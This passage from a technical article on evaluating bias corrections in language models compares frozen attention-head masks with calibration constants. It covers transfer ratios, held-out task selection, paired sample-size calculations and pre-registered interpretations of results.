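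The experimenters also need to confirm that a mask takes effect. In one of Alam's early runs, the code that should have switched off the heads had detached from the model without warning, and the results looked just like those of a mask with no effect. Alam then counted a mask's result only if the mask changed both the next-token probabilities and the generated text. A test of answer bias should also check that the permitted labels still receive most of the probability.

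Finally, the search for components must not use the target task. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026), a study of gender bias, used one benchmark to rank the heads, build the repair and test it. The paper acknowledges that the repair may suit only that benchmark and calls for separate data at each stage. The eight-head experiment may have had a similar problem. With six tasks, the experimenters could choose the heads using five, test them on the sixth, and repeat this until every task has been the target. They would also need to set the constants and make all tuning choices without using the target task.

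### Changing one thing at a time

Each test should change only one thing: the demonstrations, the template, the label words, the domain or the task. Another test should change only the questions. If a frozen correction fails on new questions under its original prompt, its failure elsewhere is weak evidence about transfer.

New demonstrations are the simplest change. The experimenters draw new solved examples and keep everything else the same, except that in some prompts they reverse which label comes last. To test new templates, they change the wording and layout but keep the labels "positive" and "negative". To test new label words, they replace those labels but keep the wording and layout. To test a new domain, they could move from film reviews to product reviews with the same prompt and labels.

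A change of task is harder to isolate because the wording of the prompt usually has to change too. Suppose the corrections come from exam questions and the target task is to judge which of two answers is better. The experimenters could reduce each exam question to two options, so that both tasks use A and B, and make the layouts as similar as possible. They could then compare how much effectiveness the corrections lose across tasks with how much they lose when only the template changes.

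The test also needs a rule for applying constants to new labels. When the options change from A–D to 1–4, an engineer could transfer A's constant to 1, which assumes that the bias is toward the first position, or could apply no constant. Both choices are defensible, so the experimenters should pick one before they see the results. If they apply no constant, the frozen constants will score the same as the uncorrected model, and a mask that improves the score by any amount will beat them. That result would matter to an engineer, but it would be little evidence of whether the old constants were accurate.

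Every pair of settings should be run in both directions, since a correction may carry over from exam questions to judging but not back.

### The transfer ratio

To measure how much of a correction survives the move, the experimenters can compute

transfer ratio = (bias with no correction − bias with the frozen correction) / (bias with no correction − bias with the re-fitted correction),

with every term measured in the target setting. A ratio of 1 means that the frozen correction removes as much bias as a re-fitted one, and 0 means that it removes none. A negative ratio means that it makes the bias worse. Ratios above 1 are possible, because the re-fitted correction may have come from an unlucky sample.

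In this invented example, the uncorrected model has a balanced RStd of 6.0 points.

| Method | RStd, frozen | RStd, re-fitted | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75 |
| Constants | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 / 3.6 = 0.67 |
| A weak correction | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.90 |

The weak correction has the best ratio because it had little effect to lose, but it leaves the most bias. An engineer choosing a frozen correction should compare the first column of numbers. The ratio measures how much that engineer gives up by not fitting again.

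The ratio becomes unstable when the re-fitted correction removes little bias. If each corrected RStd in the table could be off by 0.5 points either way, the mask's ratio could be between 0.56 and 1.0, and the weak correction's between 0.27 and 2.8. A ratio based on the flip rate would be meaningless for PriDe, because even re-fitted constants left the average flip rate unchanged.

One remedy is to report the ratio only where the re-fitted correction removes an amount of bias at least, say, three times the standard error of that amount. Quirke used a similar rule in some of the experiments on moving computations between prompts. It set validity conditions beforehand, and a test that failed them counted for neither side. The experimenters should still publish the raw figures for the excluded settings, because failing even after re-fitting is a serious weakness in a method. To summarize several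 settings, they should average the amounts of bias removed before dividing, so that one tiny denominator cannot dominate the result.

The eight-head experiment gives a rough estimate of such a ratio, but for accuracy rather than bias. The fixed heads raised average accuracy by 3.14 points and the full search by 4.00, so the ratio of the gains is 0.79. On individual datasets, it ranges from 0.29 on COPA to 1.09 on the film reviews in MR. The COPA ratio means very little because the gains are so small, 0.4 points for the fixed heads and 1.4 for the full search.

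### Accuracy and damage to other tasks

The test should also report each method's accuracy in every target setting. If a mask lowers accuracy, some bias may remain, or the mask may have removed useful signal. Experimenters can distinguish these causes by fitting new constants on top of the frozen mask. If the masked model then matches the original model with its own refitted constants, the remaining bias caused the loss. If it still does worse, the mask probably removed useful signal.

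Masks also need testing on tasks that don't involve choosing a label, such as recalling facts, arithmetic, predicting ordinary text and combining facts from several passages. The last matters because disabling retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B ruined that ability while factual recall and arithmetic survived. Calibration constants cannot cause this kind of damage because they change only the label probabilities.

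### How many questions and prompts?

To compare the accuracy of two corrections, the experimenters should run both on the same questions. Only the questions that exactly one correction gets right help show which is more accurate, because the rest affect both scores equally.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of questions:

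N = (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / d².

Here d is the difference in accuracy that the test should detect, and s² is the variance of the difference on a single question. The two z values come from the normal distribution. z₁ is 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d.

Suppose the mask is right and the constants wrong on 6% of questions, and the reverse happens on 4%. They disagree in correctness on 10% of questions, and their accuracies differ by 2 points. The difference on one question is +1, −1 or 0, so its variance is

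s² = 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996,

and the required number is

N = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 0.0996 / 0.02² = 7.85 × 249 ≈ 1,950.

Each comparison in each target setting therefore needs about 1,950 questions. Of the 12 benchmarks that Ok and colleagues used, only ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and MMLU-Pro had that many usable questions.

The number of questions needed depends on how often the two corrections disagree, falling to about 970 if they disagree on 5% of questions and rising to about 3,900 if they disagree on 20%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the smallest difference a test can reliably detect can vary between comparisons on the same dataset. If the corrections disagree on 10% of questions, a test on a 100-item dataset such as COPA can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

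Many ordinary sample-size calculators assume that the two corrections are tested on different questions. A common shortcut adjusts for shared questions by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. Kotawala shows that this shortcut gives half the correct number of questions with three of five common formulas and tools. A test with 975 questions instead of 1,950 would detect the 2-point difference only about half the time.

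The experimenters also have to allow for making several comparisons. If they make ten and divide the 5% significance level among them, z₁ rises to 2.807 and the number of questions needed for each comparison rises to about 3,300. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model for comparing more than two systems on the same questions, including questions in related groups. The experimenters could use it to compare corrections instead of systems.

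Answers to the same question in four orders are correlated, so running all four does not quadruple the effective sample. Kotawala multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × c, where m is the size of each group and c is the correlation within it. With four orders and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the test needs about 4,880 answers, or 1,220 questions in four orders each.

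Related questions can increase the number of questions needed much more. For one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, that number rose from 432 to 13,621 once Kotawala treated questions from the same subject as related. Most of the difference between those models came from particular subjects. The same could happen if a mask helps mainly in law or mathematics.

More questions also cannot make up for too few prompts, because the claim is about new prompts and the test uses only a sample of them. Suppose the mask's advantage over the constants varies between sets of demonstrations with a standard deviation of 3 points. With five sets, the standard error is 3/√5, or about 1.3 points, however many questions each set has. Detecting an average advantage of 2 points would take (2.802 × 3 / 2)², or about 18 sets. The experimenters could divide the 1,950 questions among them, a little over 100 per set.

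The amount of computing looks manageable. Each question needs 22 runs per order, 19 with random masks and one each with the frozen mask, the re-fitted mask and no mask. Constants need no extra runs, since the experimenters apply them to stored probabilities. With five types of change, 1,950 questions and four orders, the total is about 860,000 runs per model, not counting the searches. Ok and colleagues did about 1.6 million runs on HellaSwag alone, though their main prompts were short because they had no demonstrations.

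### Predictions to fix in advance

The experimenters should write down how they will interpret each result before running the test. Alam recorded four predictions about what a set of heads responded to, and two failed even though several earlier correlations had seemed to support the underlying idea. The interpretations for frozen masks and constants could be as follows.

| Result | Interpretation |
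|---|---|
| The frozen mask is about as good as the re-fitted one under every change, while frozen constants are clearly worse than re-fitted ones | Supports the strong claim that a repair at the source lasts and constants do not |
| The frozen mask leaves less bias than the frozen constants under every change, is at least as accurate, and beats all 19 random sets | Supports the modest claim that the mask is the better frozen correction |
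| The frozen constants leave no more bias than the frozen mask under every change, and are at least as accurate | Favours constants, which are also easier to fit |
| The mask wins under some changes and the constants under others | The answer depends on the type of change |
| Random heads do as well as the chosen ones | Masking may help, but finding the source of the bias does not |

The fourth result seems most likely. A mask should do well when the demonstrations change, if it covers the heads that follow the last demonstration. Constants for option letters should hold up when only the exam subject changes, as PriDe's did in 2023. There is too little evidence to predict which would do better on a new template.

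Failing to find a difference between two corrections doesn't show that they perform equally well. With 1,950 questions, and the corrections disagreeing on 10% of them, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 points on either side of the measured difference. If the experimenters decide beforehand that differences under 2 points don't matter, a measured difference of 0.3 would count as a tie, because the interval runs from −1.1 to 1.7. A measured difference of 1.0 would be inconclusive, because the interval would extend to 2.4.

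Showing that the answer depends on the type of change takes more data. The experimenters have to compare the mask's advantage with new demonstrations to its advantage with new templates, because a significant win in the first test and a non-significant result in the second do not show that the two advantages differ. If the tests use different questions, the variances of the two estimates add, and detecting a 2-point difference between the advantages takes about 3,900 questions in each test.
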